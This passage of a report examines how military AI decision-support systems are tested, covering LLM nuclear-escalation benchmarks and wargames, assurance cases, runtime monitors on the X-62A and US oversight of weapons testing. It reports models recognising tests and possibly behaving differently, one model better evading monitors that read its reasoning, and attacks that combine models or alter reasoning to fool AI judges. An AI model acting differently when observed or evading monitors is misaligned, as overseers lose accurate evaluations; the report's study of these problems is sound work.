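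Human staffs have the same faults. Two staffs given the same intelligence will write different plans, and officers remember, guess and misread orders. But armed forces have long experience of how officers go wrong, and one officer's bad guess doesn't automatically appear on every screen in the fleet.

### Different answers to the same question

Variation between runs is the easiest of these problems to measure. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight language models to advise governments in 151 invented situations. Changing the countries and adding sentences turned these into 9,514 questions, and each model answered every question five times. In the situations about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

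On average, a model answered only 43% of the escalation questions the same way in all five runs. The figure was 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

The researchers shuffled the options before each run, but this probably explains little of the disagreement, because the models only slightly preferred particular positions in the list. They also ran the models at a setting that allows random variation. A stricter setting might have reduced that variation, though Richard and colleagues cite research in which answers varied substantially even at settings that users expect to remove randomness.

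A model can be consistent and still give unsafe answers. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

Consistent and random errors can produce the same test score. Suppose a targeting assistant gets 90 of 100 test cases right when each is run once. It may always fail on the same ten cases, so testers can look for what those cases have in common and restrict its use. Or it may have a 10% chance of failing on any case, however easy. Testers can't tell which from one run per case, but they can from five. An assistant that always fails on the same ten cases would get all five runs right on 90% of the cases, while one with random errors would do so on only about 59%.

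Passing a case once is also weak evidence that an agent will pass it again. By the trial-count formula, if an agent fails a case in 1 run out of 10 on average, testers would need to run that case 29 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Variation can also make a useless update look like an improvement. A system with a true success rate of 80% will quite often score 76% or 84% on 100 cases, so a gain of three points after an update may be luck. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent methods for coordinating several agents, which found that the reported effects of seven were smaller than the variation between runs.

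Small differences in an agent's behavior accumulate because each step starts from the result of the previous one. If an agent gets 99% of its steps right and its errors are independent, it will complete a 50-step task without an error only about 61% of the time. Some of those errors will be harmless, and a good agent may notice and correct others, so testers have to measure performance on the whole task as well as on each step.

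### Models that recognise a test

A language model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did so, citing the model's system card, the technical report a developer publishes with a new model. A later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from a behavioural audit, according to *Overview*, a summary of that model's card.

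OpenAI's models show similar signs. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, found awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reports more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The system card also reports that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

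The percentages come from different tests and measure different things, so they don't establish a trend. None comes from a military system. A model that considers whether it is being tested may also behave just as it otherwise would.

If recognition does change behaviour, it biases the score. Let f be the failure rate when the model does not recognise a test, and s the share of test cases that it recognises. If the model never fails in those cases, and recognises easy and hard cases equally often, then:

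measured failure rate = f × (1 − s)

With f at 5% and s at 41%, testers would measure a failure rate of about 3%. That error is fairly modest, but it could be much larger if the cases the model recognises as tests are mainly the dangerous ones. A staged nuclear crisis probably looks more like a test than a routine supply request does. If the model failed only in such crises and recognised every staged one, testers would measure a failure rate of zero. Running more trials would not correct the error, just as it would not correct for a flawed simulator.

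OpenAI acknowledged in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers to consider that absence alongside its findings on awareness of evaluation.

The bias could also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when researchers asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. A model that is cautious in real use might therefore be aggressive in a wargame. A model might also mistake a real crisis for another game, which would be more worrying.

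### Errors that spread between agents

When agents work in a chain, one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input. Richard and colleagues describe how an error can gain authority each time an agent relays it. They cite research finding that whether the error grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself.

Agents often exchange summaries in ordinary language, and small changes in wording can easily remove the uncertainty in the original. One agent might report that a vehicle is "possibly a missile launcher", a second might shorten this to "missile launcher", and a third might plan a strike on the vehicle.

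Copies of one report can also look like independent confirmation. If a radar contact is 60% likely to be hostile, the odds are 1.5 to 1. A report that is three times as likely if the contact is hostile as if it is harmless raises the odds to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. But if three agents relay this report, and the agent that combines their work counts it three times, the odds become 1.5 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 40.5 to 1, which is about 98%. In the earlier example of a warship that might be facing an airliner, the threshold for firing was 91%, so this mistake would lead the crew to shoot when the correct calculation supports holding fire.

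Testing each agent separately can miss this, because every agent has passed on the report accurately. Richard and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment in which an attacker tried to get harmful outputs from two AI models. The attacker succeeded less than 3% of the time with either model alone, but 43% of the time by combining them. The experiment shows that models that seem safe separately can be unsafe together, although it tested deliberate misuse rather than a command system.

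Alliances make the problem harder because the connected systems belong to different countries. In the study's coalition scenario, each ally has its own decision-support agent, and another agent combines their outputs. When a new ally's system joins during an operation, with its own rules of engagement, secrecy rules and chain of authority, the list of connected systems that testers certified is out of date. The new system also changes who exchanges information with whom, perhaps without a decision by any national authority, though technicians may see only a new connection.

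Even a shared word could cause errors if countries define it differently. One country's software might label a target "confirmed" when two sensors agree, while another's might do so only after an analyst has checked it. The combining agent could then treat an unchecked target as a checked one.

Testers cannot try every combination of the allies' software versions or of battlefield conditions. They can try the most likely ones, but a country that nobody had planned for may join the war.

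### Opposing systems and the flash crash

Allies can agree to test their systems together, but an enemy will not provide its software for a trial, so testers can't observe how the two sides' systems will react to each other.

In a simple model, each side's software responds to the other's last move, for instance by launching drones, and the strength of each response is a fixed multiple of the strength of that move. If the multiples are a and b, each full exchange multiplies the level of activity by a × b, so activity fades if a × b is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

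If both multiples are 1.2, the activity will be about 38 times as high after ten exchanges. At two seconds per response, those 20 responses take 40 seconds, which leaves people little time to work out what is happening and stop it. Testers on one side can measure their own side's multiple, and 1.2 may seem moderate. But they don't know the enemy's multiple, so they can't tell whether the activity would grow like this or fade, as it would if the enemy's multiple were 0.8.

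Something similar happened in the US stock market on May 6, 2010, in what became known as the flash crash. Share prices plunged within minutes and then largely recovered. The two federal market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed the events in a joint report that September. A large investor had started a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures (contracts whose value follows the market) worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

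High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and soon began selling them, mostly to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the investor's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. Futures prices steadied and began to recover.

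The investor's program followed its instructions, and a test on an ordinary day would probably have found nothing wrong with it. The danger came from its rule about volume combined with other traders' reactions. People still disagree about how much the program contributed to the crash. US prosecutors later charged a trader in London, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake orders that had also helped cause it. An enemy could similarly try to trigger a targeting system with false signals.

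The comparison with war is imperfect. A military spiral would probably be slower, because weapons take longer to launch than trades take to execute, and an army can run out of missiles. But the exchange could stop every trader at once, and exchanges later cancelled many of the most extreme share trades, whereas nobody can stop two armies that way or undo a missile strike.

### Nuclear crises played by language models

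Researchers have studied escalation between AI systems by letting language models lead opposing states in simulated crises. In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) gave five models control of invented nations. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, most of the models escalated, and some began arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. In another early study, which used a US–China wargame, models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. The models in both studies are now long out of date.

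A more recent experiment used stronger models and longer games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other, and against copies of themselves, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. The models led two invented nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from it. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

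In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
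| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times because a rule that simulated accidents replaced its choice with a more extreme action. The rule had a 5% to 15% chance of doing this when a model chose a nuclear-level action. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a wider nuclear campaign in the other.

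The models never chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession or surrender, even when they were losing. Threats seldom made an opponent back down. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions.

These rates are weak evidence about real crises, partly because the rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side with enough territory won outright. The models' instructions also described one leader as unpredictable and tolerant of high risks.

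Real leaders have advisers, allies and generals who may object, and they know that millions of people could die. Only AI models played Payne's games, so there is no human rate for comparison. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all the findings and calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial".

The results also depend heavily on the format. Jensen and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, and every model in their study recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers about escalation. Part of the difference is that a game offers many chances to escalate. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in 28% of 16-turn games. The rest of the gap, from 28% to GPT-5.2's 64%, presumably comes from the rules, the scenarios and the opponents' behaviour.

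Smaller changes also affect what models recommend. In Jensen and colleagues' study, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike 10% of the time when advising the United States and 31% when advising North Korea, which may partly reflect real differences in nuclear policy. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* gave nine models the same crisis history and varied only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

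The games are more useful for finding conditions that a test should include, such as a deadline. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 1 of 6 cases, counting each side separately when it played itself. With a deadline, it did so in 8 of 8. If deadlines made no difference and the cases were independent, such an uneven split would occur only about three times in 1,000. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't attribute the whole change to time pressure. But testers who had used only the games without a deadline would have rated GPT-5.2 a cautious adviser and badly misjudged how it played with one.

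## What an adequate evaluation would contain

Before anyone relies on a test result, evaluators need a reason to believe it will hold in real use. They write down such reasons in an assurance case so that others can challenge them. Richard and colleagues divide a case into claims, evidence and argument. Claims state what must be true for the system to be acceptable in its intended use, and evidence is what testers have observed that bears on those claims. The argument explains why observations made under test conditions support a claim about real use. They consider the argument the weak part of the case for AI agents, because testers can complete every required test without showing that the results apply to real use.

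Suppose a navy wants a recommender that advises a ship's crew whether to fire at an incoming object. It reads the ship's radar tracks and identification signals and puts "engage" or "hold" beside each track, with a short reason. It is not connected to the launcher. As in the earlier missile-defence example, the crew has 30 seconds to decide.

### The mission envelope

The case begins with a mission envelope, the declared role, place and conditions within which the crew may rely on the system. For this recommender it might read:

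- The ship belongs to one named class, and its crew has passed the recommender course.
- The ship is in open sea, with no more than ten unidentified tracks within 50 km.
- Incoming objects fly no faster than 300 metres per second.
- The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft works, and jamming stays below a stated strength.
- The software is version 1.0, with a library of radar signatures from a stated date.

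The ship should be able to check each condition of the operating envelope itself. A limit on jamming is useful because the ship's receivers can measure jamming. A condition such as "no unfamiliar decoys" would be useless, because the crew couldn't tell when it had failed. Outside the envelope, the recommender goes blank and crew members return to the older display, so they have to keep practising with it.

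Engineers of driverless cars declare a similar envelope of weather, road types and speeds. Richard and colleagues think the idea transfers only partly to military command, because an enemy can choose to fight outside the declared conditions. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a planned flight test, restricts the flights to clear weather and a fixed band of altitudes. Testers can keep to such limits by leaving the aircraft on the ground in fog, but a warship's crew can't delay an enemy attack until conditions fall within the envelope.

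### The claims and their limits

The limit for airliners comes from the earlier calculation for a warship. The others are choices that a navy would have to defend.

| Claim | Limit | Trials without a failure needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| The ship rarely fires at an airliner | 1 in 10,000 airliner tracks | about 30,000 |
| The ship rarely fires at a friendly military aircraft | 1 in 1,000 friendly tracks | about 3,000 |
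| The recommender rarely misses a missile | 1 in 20 missiles | 59 |
| The advice leaves the crew at least 20 of its 30 seconds | all but 1 in 100 tracks | 299 |
| Crews make fewer false alarms and fewer misses with the recommender than without it | a measurable improvement in both | depends on the size of the improvement |

The trial counts use the same 95% standard as before. The case also has to include the limit on misses, because a recommender that always advised holding fire would satisfy the first two claims.

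### Dividing the limit among layers of protection

The recommender doesn't have to meet the airliner limit alone. The navy can add a runtime monitor, a separate mechanism that checks a system's actions while the system is running and blocks those that break set rules. The crew can also reject bad advice.

Suppose the recommender is wrong 1 time in 100, the monitor misses 10% of those errors, and the crew misses 50% of the errors that get past the monitor. If the three fail independently, the crew acts on wrong advice 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0005 of the time, or once in 2,000 recommendations.

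But the layers on a real ship share radars, databases and identification equipment. Suppose 10% of the recommender's errors come from bad data on which all three layers rely. Those errors defeat every layer. If e is the recommender's error rate, s the share of errors with such a common cause, and m and c the shares of the other errors that the monitor and the crew miss, then the combined error rate is:

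e × [s + (1 − s) × m × c]

Here that is 0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.00145, or about 1 in 690. This is almost three times the figure for independent layers, and common causes account for more than two thirds of it.

Common causes also change what is worth improving. If the layers were independent, a monitor that missed 1% of errors instead of 10% would cut the combined rate tenfold. With common causes, the better monitor cuts it only from 0.00145 to about 0.00105. Halving the share of common causes instead would cut it to about 0.00098. Connecting the monitor to a different sensor could therefore help more than rewriting its software.

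To meet the airliner limit with these layers, the recommender's own false-alarm rate on airliners must be below 1 in 500 if the layers are independent, and below 1 in 1,450 if the common causes are included. A recommender that is wrong 1 time in 100 fails in both cases. Testers can show a rate below 1 in 1,450 with about 4,350 clean tracks instead of 30,000, which looks like a large reduction in testing.

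The saving is smaller than it appears, because someone must also show that the other layers let through no more than 14.5% of the recommender's errors. To show this, testers must see the layers stop about 20 errors without a miss. A recommender that errs once in 1,450 tracks needs about 29,000 tracks to produce that many. Testers can avoid this wait only by planting errors, but if they plant them in the radar picture and real errors come from the identification equipment, they will measure the wrong layer's weaknesses.

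### Runtime monitors and the X-62A

The ship's monitor might block "engage" advice for any track that returns a valid friendly code, or that climbs along a published air route at an airliner's speed. Engineers can test a few short rules like these far more thoroughly than a neural network. A monitor also needs a simpler fallback mode to switch to when it intervenes.

The best public example is the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that AI can fly. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a monitor that they tested on it in September 2024. The monitor repeats three steps throughout the flight:

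1. It predicts what would happen if the aircraft now began its fallback manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn.
2. It finds the smallest margin, h, between the aircraft and any of its limits during that turn, such as a minimum altitude or the edge of the permitted airspace.
3. It mixes the pilot's command with the fallback command.

The mixture is:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback command, with λ = e^(−βh)

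β is a positive number that sets how sharply the monitor intervenes. Far from any limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. The fallback has about 5% of the control when βh falls to 3, half at 0.7, and all of it when the margin reaches zero.

On five flights, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, airspace and g-force, and the monitor passed all 14 test points. The aircraft still exceeded the g-force limit by fractions of a g, because its controls respond in a more complicated way than the monitor's model represents. It also bobbed up and down while the pilot pushed against the altitude limit. Singletary and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical guarantee depends on the model, which represents the aircraft as a single point and leaves out wind.

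Fourteen successes show only that the failure rate is below about 19%. A human attacker also may not try what an AI pilot would do, and Singletary heads a company that develops such software. Even so, this was a better test than most because someone was trying to make the monitor fail.

The AI flights on the same aircraft show how testers can approach danger in steps. AI agents first beat human pilots five times out of five in simulated dogfights, but they had not yet learned the safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). Their wins therefore did not show that they could fly safely. AI first flew the real aircraft in December 2022, with a safety pilot aboard. According to DARPA (2023), the programme skipped a planned phase with smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more.

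In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. The safety pilots could switch off the AI but never had to during the dogfights. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, so those flights can't count as 21 trials of one system.

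Newer tests use live sensor data. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), the maker's own announcement, reports that in April 2026 an AI agent used an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A towards airborne targets and completed 27 intercepts in eight flights. Even if no attempt failed, 27 successes would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 10%. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that the Test Pilot School also tested improved safety rules that keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user. By July the Air Force had begun autonomy tests on other modified F-16s, according to Stassis's *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (2026).

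Testers have to count the false alarms of a ship's monitor because a ship under missile attack has no safe fallback. An aircraft near the edge of its airspace can safely turn away, but on the ship, holding fire can kill people, just as firing can. If the monitor wrongly blocks 2% of correct "engage" advice, the crew sees that advice for only about 93% of missiles instead of 95%, which breaks the limit on misses. The display should also tell the crew why the monitor stepped in.

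### Gathering the evidence, from recorded tracks to service at sea

Component tests come first because they are cheap. Testers replay recorded tracks of airliners, friendly aircraft and missiles whose identities they know, then count errors and measure response times. The purchase contract has to allow these tests. Porter and colleagues want testers to have rights to a system's decision software and its data, because commercial secrecy has already kept testers from seeing how several military systems work.

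An opposing team then spends some weeks trying to make the recommender fail. It might copy a friendly code, feed the radar false tracks or let the signature library go out of date. It should attack the recommender, monitor and display together. Richard and colleagues also recommend attacking the assembled system, but they call the practice immature and note that even the leading AI companies have no common public protocol for it.

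Porter and colleagues would also measure how fast an enemy could find new weaknesses compared with how fast the force could fix them. If the opposing team finds one every three weeks and each takes eight weeks to fix, the fleet will have between two and three open weaknesses at any time.

Testers can then use a simulator that engineers have checked against live trials to combine the faults that the opposing team found. They could add a saturation attack, a change of shift and a radar failure to each fault, and look for combinations that push the system past its limits. The worst combinations go into the live trials.

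In the live trials, ordinary crews handle friendly jets and target drones with and without the recommender. Testers plant errors to measure how many the crews catch. If the true catch rate is 70%, testers need about 40 planted errors to have a good chance of showing that it is above the required 50%. They should spread these errors over at least ten crews.

Next, the recommender goes to sea and records its advice on every track without showing it to the crew. If ten ships each track 200 airliners a day, they will collect 30,000 tracks in 15 days. Airliners broadcast their identity, so a computer can do most of the scoring. But many of these tracks will be the same scheduled flights day after day, so the ships should operate in several seas.

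Among tracks without a broadcast identity, analysts can first review those on which the crew and the software disagreed. If these are 1% of 30,000 tracks, reviewing all 300 at 20 minutes each takes 100 hours. Analysts also need to check a random sample of the agreements, because reviewing disagreements can't reveal errors that the crew and the software both made, and these common-cause errors matter most. Silent running also provides few missiles, so it provides little evidence about misses.

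In a war, people may die because of the delay. Suppose the ten ships expect three missile attacks during those 15 days, and the recommender would raise the chance of stopping each missile by five percentage points. If each hit kills 30 people, keeping the recommender silent would mean 4.5 more deaths on average. If it has a hidden flaw that would lead a crew to shoot down an airliner, using it at once would kill 290 people. Immediate use therefore saves lives on average only if the chance of such a flaw is below about 1.6%, and few evaluators could honestly claim that before the silent trial.

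Release then happens in stages. The navy could first switch on only the warning that a track the crew considers hostile may be friendly. A wrong warning could delay a necessary shot, but it couldn't cause a shot that the crew was not already considering. After that, one ship could use the full advice in exercises, then a few ships could use it on deployment with an extra officer on watch, and finally the whole fleet could use it. Each stage needs a pass criterion and a procedure for reversing the release.

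The navy continues monitoring the system in service. At the limit of 1 in 1,450, the ten ships would produce about ten false alarms on airliners a week. If the navy investigates after any week with 20 or more, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once in 290 weeks. If the true rate doubles, only about half of the weeks will trigger an investigation, so the increase could easily go unnoticed for two weeks or more.

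Slower changes are harder to catch. Richard and colleagues warn that software which keeps updating its definition of normal behaviour can come to treat a gradual decline as normal. They suggest keeping a frozen copy of the certified system, feeding it a sample of live inputs and comparing its answers with those of the system in service. The comparison reveals changes in the software, but both versions could be equally wrong about a new missile.

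### The argument and the doubts that remain

The evaluators now have to explain why this evidence applies to a ship under attack. For each difference between the tests and real use, they state why the evidence might still hold and what they don't know.

| Difference between test and use | Why the evidence may still apply | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running covered mostly peacetime traffic | It included days when closed airspace forced airliners to divert | Traffic during a large missile attack may look different |
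| Testers planted most of the errors that the monitor and crews had to catch | They copied the errors from real equipment faults | Real errors may have more causes in common |
| Crews knew that nobody would die | Some sessions were long, uneventful and late at night | Fear may change what crews do |
| Target drones took the place of enemy missiles | Their speed and radar reflection match intelligence estimates | The estimates may be wrong, or the enemy may change the missile |

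Richard and colleagues want each remaining doubt to have a named owner. An empty last column would be a bad sign. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory, says evaluators who find no negative evidence "probably haven't looked hard enough".

### When the evidence expires

Evidence can become invalid when the system changes, time passes or behaviour drifts. The case should state in advance which evidence each of these events invalidates and what the crew should do until new evidence is available.

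| Event | Evidence that expires | Until new evidence arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain the model | All trials of the recommender, alone or with a crew | The old version advises while the new one runs silently |
| The navy changes the display or shortens the course | Live trials with operators | An extra officer joins the watch |
| Twelve months pass | Live trials with operators, and the threat models in the simulator | The authority renews or restricts the approval |
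| False alarms reach 20 in a week | The airliner claim | The recommender gives only warnings about friendly aircraft |
| The enemy fields a new missile | The claim about misses | The crew uses its older display for that type |

Most of these events move the recommender back a stage instead of switching it off, because commanders would probably ignore a rule that left them without it during a war.

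The signature library needs its own rule because the navy updates it every week. Suppose 10,000 clean tracks have shown that the false-alarm rate is below 0.03%, and the limit of 1 in 1,450 is about 0.07%. If each update changes the advice on 0.01% of tracks, and in the worst case every change is for the worse, the false-alarm rate could exceed the limit in just under four weeks. Tripling the number of trials would add only two weeks. It would be better to rerun all 10,000 recorded tracks after each update, which takes less than three hours at one second per track.

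The navy could borrow rules from other industries. Richard and colleagues cite aviation and nuclear power, where an approval is reopened when a system's behaviour changes, and American medical-device rules, which let a manufacturer get a limited range of changes approved in advance. The navy could likewise approve additions to the signature library in advance, while any retraining of the model would still need a new case.

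### What the main guidance asks for

The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook is for government teams that plan and run developmental tests. It recommends involving testers from the start, writing requirements that a practical test programme can check, and using early results to shape how the force will use the system. It also includes an architecture for runtime monitoring. The Department left generative AI testing to later editions, so the guidebook offers little help with agents built on language models.

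According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), how much testing is enough depends on urgency, risk, scale and users' needs. The study puts more weight on what happens after a system is fielded. The National Academies want the Air Force to detect when a model departs from expected performance, retrain it, and test the new version under both the old and the new conditions. They found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for this.

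Britain's rules come closest to the case for the ship. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) separates compulsory requirements ("must") from recommended practice ("should"). According to Burges Salmon's *Implementing dependable AI in Defence*, a law firm's summary, the rules cover a defined operating domain, continuous monitoring and the inclusion of AI risks in wider safety cases. The ministry does not list which kinds of system comply, because it considers compliance to depend on how a system does something, not on what it does. In its cover note, the ministry calls the rules an "aiming point or ideal end state", since many of the supporting tools were still in development. It says teams that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will comply.

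All such rules depend on knowing which systems contain AI. Porter and colleagues recall that when the Pentagon's AI centre asked AI programmes to identify themselves, none replied, although the centre had counted several hundred.

Richard and colleagues are the most specific about methods. They conclude that the public record can't support a broad claim that an agent is safe, and propose ten narrower claims instead.

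| Claim about an AI agent | Best available method | How far it works |
|---|---|---|
| Users can trust it in one declared role and context | Tests sampled from a declared envelope | Well for cars, less well against an enemy |
| Testers can recognise a bad plan even if the final answer looks good | Checking each step, sometimes with another AI as judge | Useful for exploring, too unreliable for certification |
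| A checker tests the most serious actions against rules first | A runtime monitor | Well for precise rules, poorly for broad goals |
| Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from noise | Repeated runs and a baseline | Usable, though averages can hide local instability |
| Testers can find the cause of a change | Activity logs, replayed runs and altered memories | Logs show what was involved, not what caused the change |
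| A correction reaches every copy of a wrong belief in time | Tracing what each belief influenced | Current designs often fail |
| Tests of the parts are backed by tests of the whole | Varying how the agents are connected, and attacking the assembly | Immature |
| Testers can observe the messages between agents | Distorting messages and recording handovers | Early |
| Testers can trace an error to its origin | Planting faults and following them | An old method, still new for agents |
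| Testers detect unexpected group behaviour | Measures of stability over time | No validated thresholds yet |

AI judges show why the second claim is difficult. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. An enemy who could influence that reasoning could therefore get a bad plan past the judge.

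Most of the later rows do not apply to the ship's recommender. It has a single job, keeps no memory between tracks and exchanges no messages with other agents, so there are no spreading beliefs to correct and no group behaviour to detect. Where lives depend on a quick answer, this is a strong reason to choose a simple design, even if an agent would be more flexible. A planning agent on a network like the Pentagon's would need all ten claims, and for several of them nobody yet has a method that could support approval.

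### Can an assurance case become mere paperwork?

Critics of assurance cases worry, with reason, that contractors will write them to win approval. In 2006 a fire on a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan killed all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the fire hazard, and that people involved had treated the safety case as a formality because they assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Richard and colleagues see the same risk for AI.

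Defenders can reply that the assumptions exist whether or not anyone writes them down. A navy that fielded the recommender without a case would still be assuming that planted errors resemble real ones, but nobody would have to defend that assumption. Porter and colleagues add that forces are already fielding such systems and won't wait for perfect methods, so critics need to offer an alternative.

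This is a better reason to write a case than to trust one. A case deserves more trust if people who gain nothing from approval have tried to find flaws in its argument, and if its numbers are updated from live records after deployment. For each claim, the case should also name an observation that would make the navy withdraw that claim. For the airliner claim, one such observation would be a silent-running record in which the recommender marked an airliner "engage", the monitor let the advice through, and the crew had independently called the same track hostile.

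## Who decides that a system has been tested enough

If the ship's recommender were a US programme, an acquisition official would decide whether the fleet gets it, not the evaluators who wrote its assurance case. The contractor and the Navy's programme office run the developmental tests. The Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force then tries the system with ordinary sailors and reports the results. For larger programmes, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, approves the operational test plan and sends a separate assessment to the defense secretary and Congress. The acquisition official weighs all this against cost and need before deciding.

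Other officials accept the remaining safety risks, and military lawyers check that any new weapon is lawful. A commander then chooses when to use the system and is responsible for the order to fire. If a ship with the recommender shot down an airliner, investigators would start with the captain, as they did after the *Gettysburg* incident, and the official who approved the software might have left the job years earlier.

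### The independent test office

Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in September 1983. Until then the armed services had largely judged their own weapons, and test results reached the defense secretary through officials who were also responsible for developing and buying those weapons. Many members of Congress suspected that these officials softened bad results before reporting them to the secretary. The Director is a civilian who needs Senate confirmation, reports directly to the secretary and sends Congress an annual report.

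The new office soon influenced a procurement decision. In August 1985, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun that had cost about $1.8 billion, after operational tests showed it was little better than the weapons it was meant to replace.

But the Director can't veto a weapon. By law, a major weapon must complete its operational test before the Pentagon moves beyond low-rate production, and the Director must report whether the test was adequate and the weapon effective. The Pentagon may use the weapon in combat before then, as long as the Director reports on it as soon as practicable. Limiting production gives Congress some leverage over missiles, which factories build over many years, but much less over software, because a programme office can copy a finished program to 500 ships almost as cheaply as to one.

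On May 28, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive) and to end its contractor support. He cited an internal review that found redundant work not required by law, and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The limit of 46 still appears to apply. The office had only acting heads from January 2025 until Amy Henninger became Director in March 2026.

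Halving the office as the Pentagon fields more AI leaves fewer people to notice when a test plan omits jamming or tired crews. It does not halve the amount of testing, because the services run most of the tests.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Autonomous weapons must also comply with Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued in November 2012 and the Pentagon last revised in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive does not ban these weapons, but it requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request further input from an operator. If machine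 learning changes how the weapon operates, testers must retest it.

Most new autonomous weapons also need senior approval before development and again before fielding. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy must approve both times, along with the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. DOT&E only has a seat on a working group that advises them. The deputy secretary can waive the review for "urgent military need", but the fiscal 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any such waiver.

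The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires a new review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those covered by the approval. Replacing one language model with another might well qualify, but someone has to decide how large a difference is substantial.

Software that only recommends targets can be exempt from the senior review in two ways. The directive covers only weapon systems, which may exclude a stand-alone planning or targeting tool. If the software is part of a weapon but a person selects each target, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, whether that person has three seconds or a day to check the recommendation.

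The directive also exempts supervised autonomous weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against time-critical attacks, which seems to cover many uses of the automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot. This exemption makes sense because these weapons are long-established and slow approval could leave a base undefended. The exempt weapons still go through the ordinary tests.

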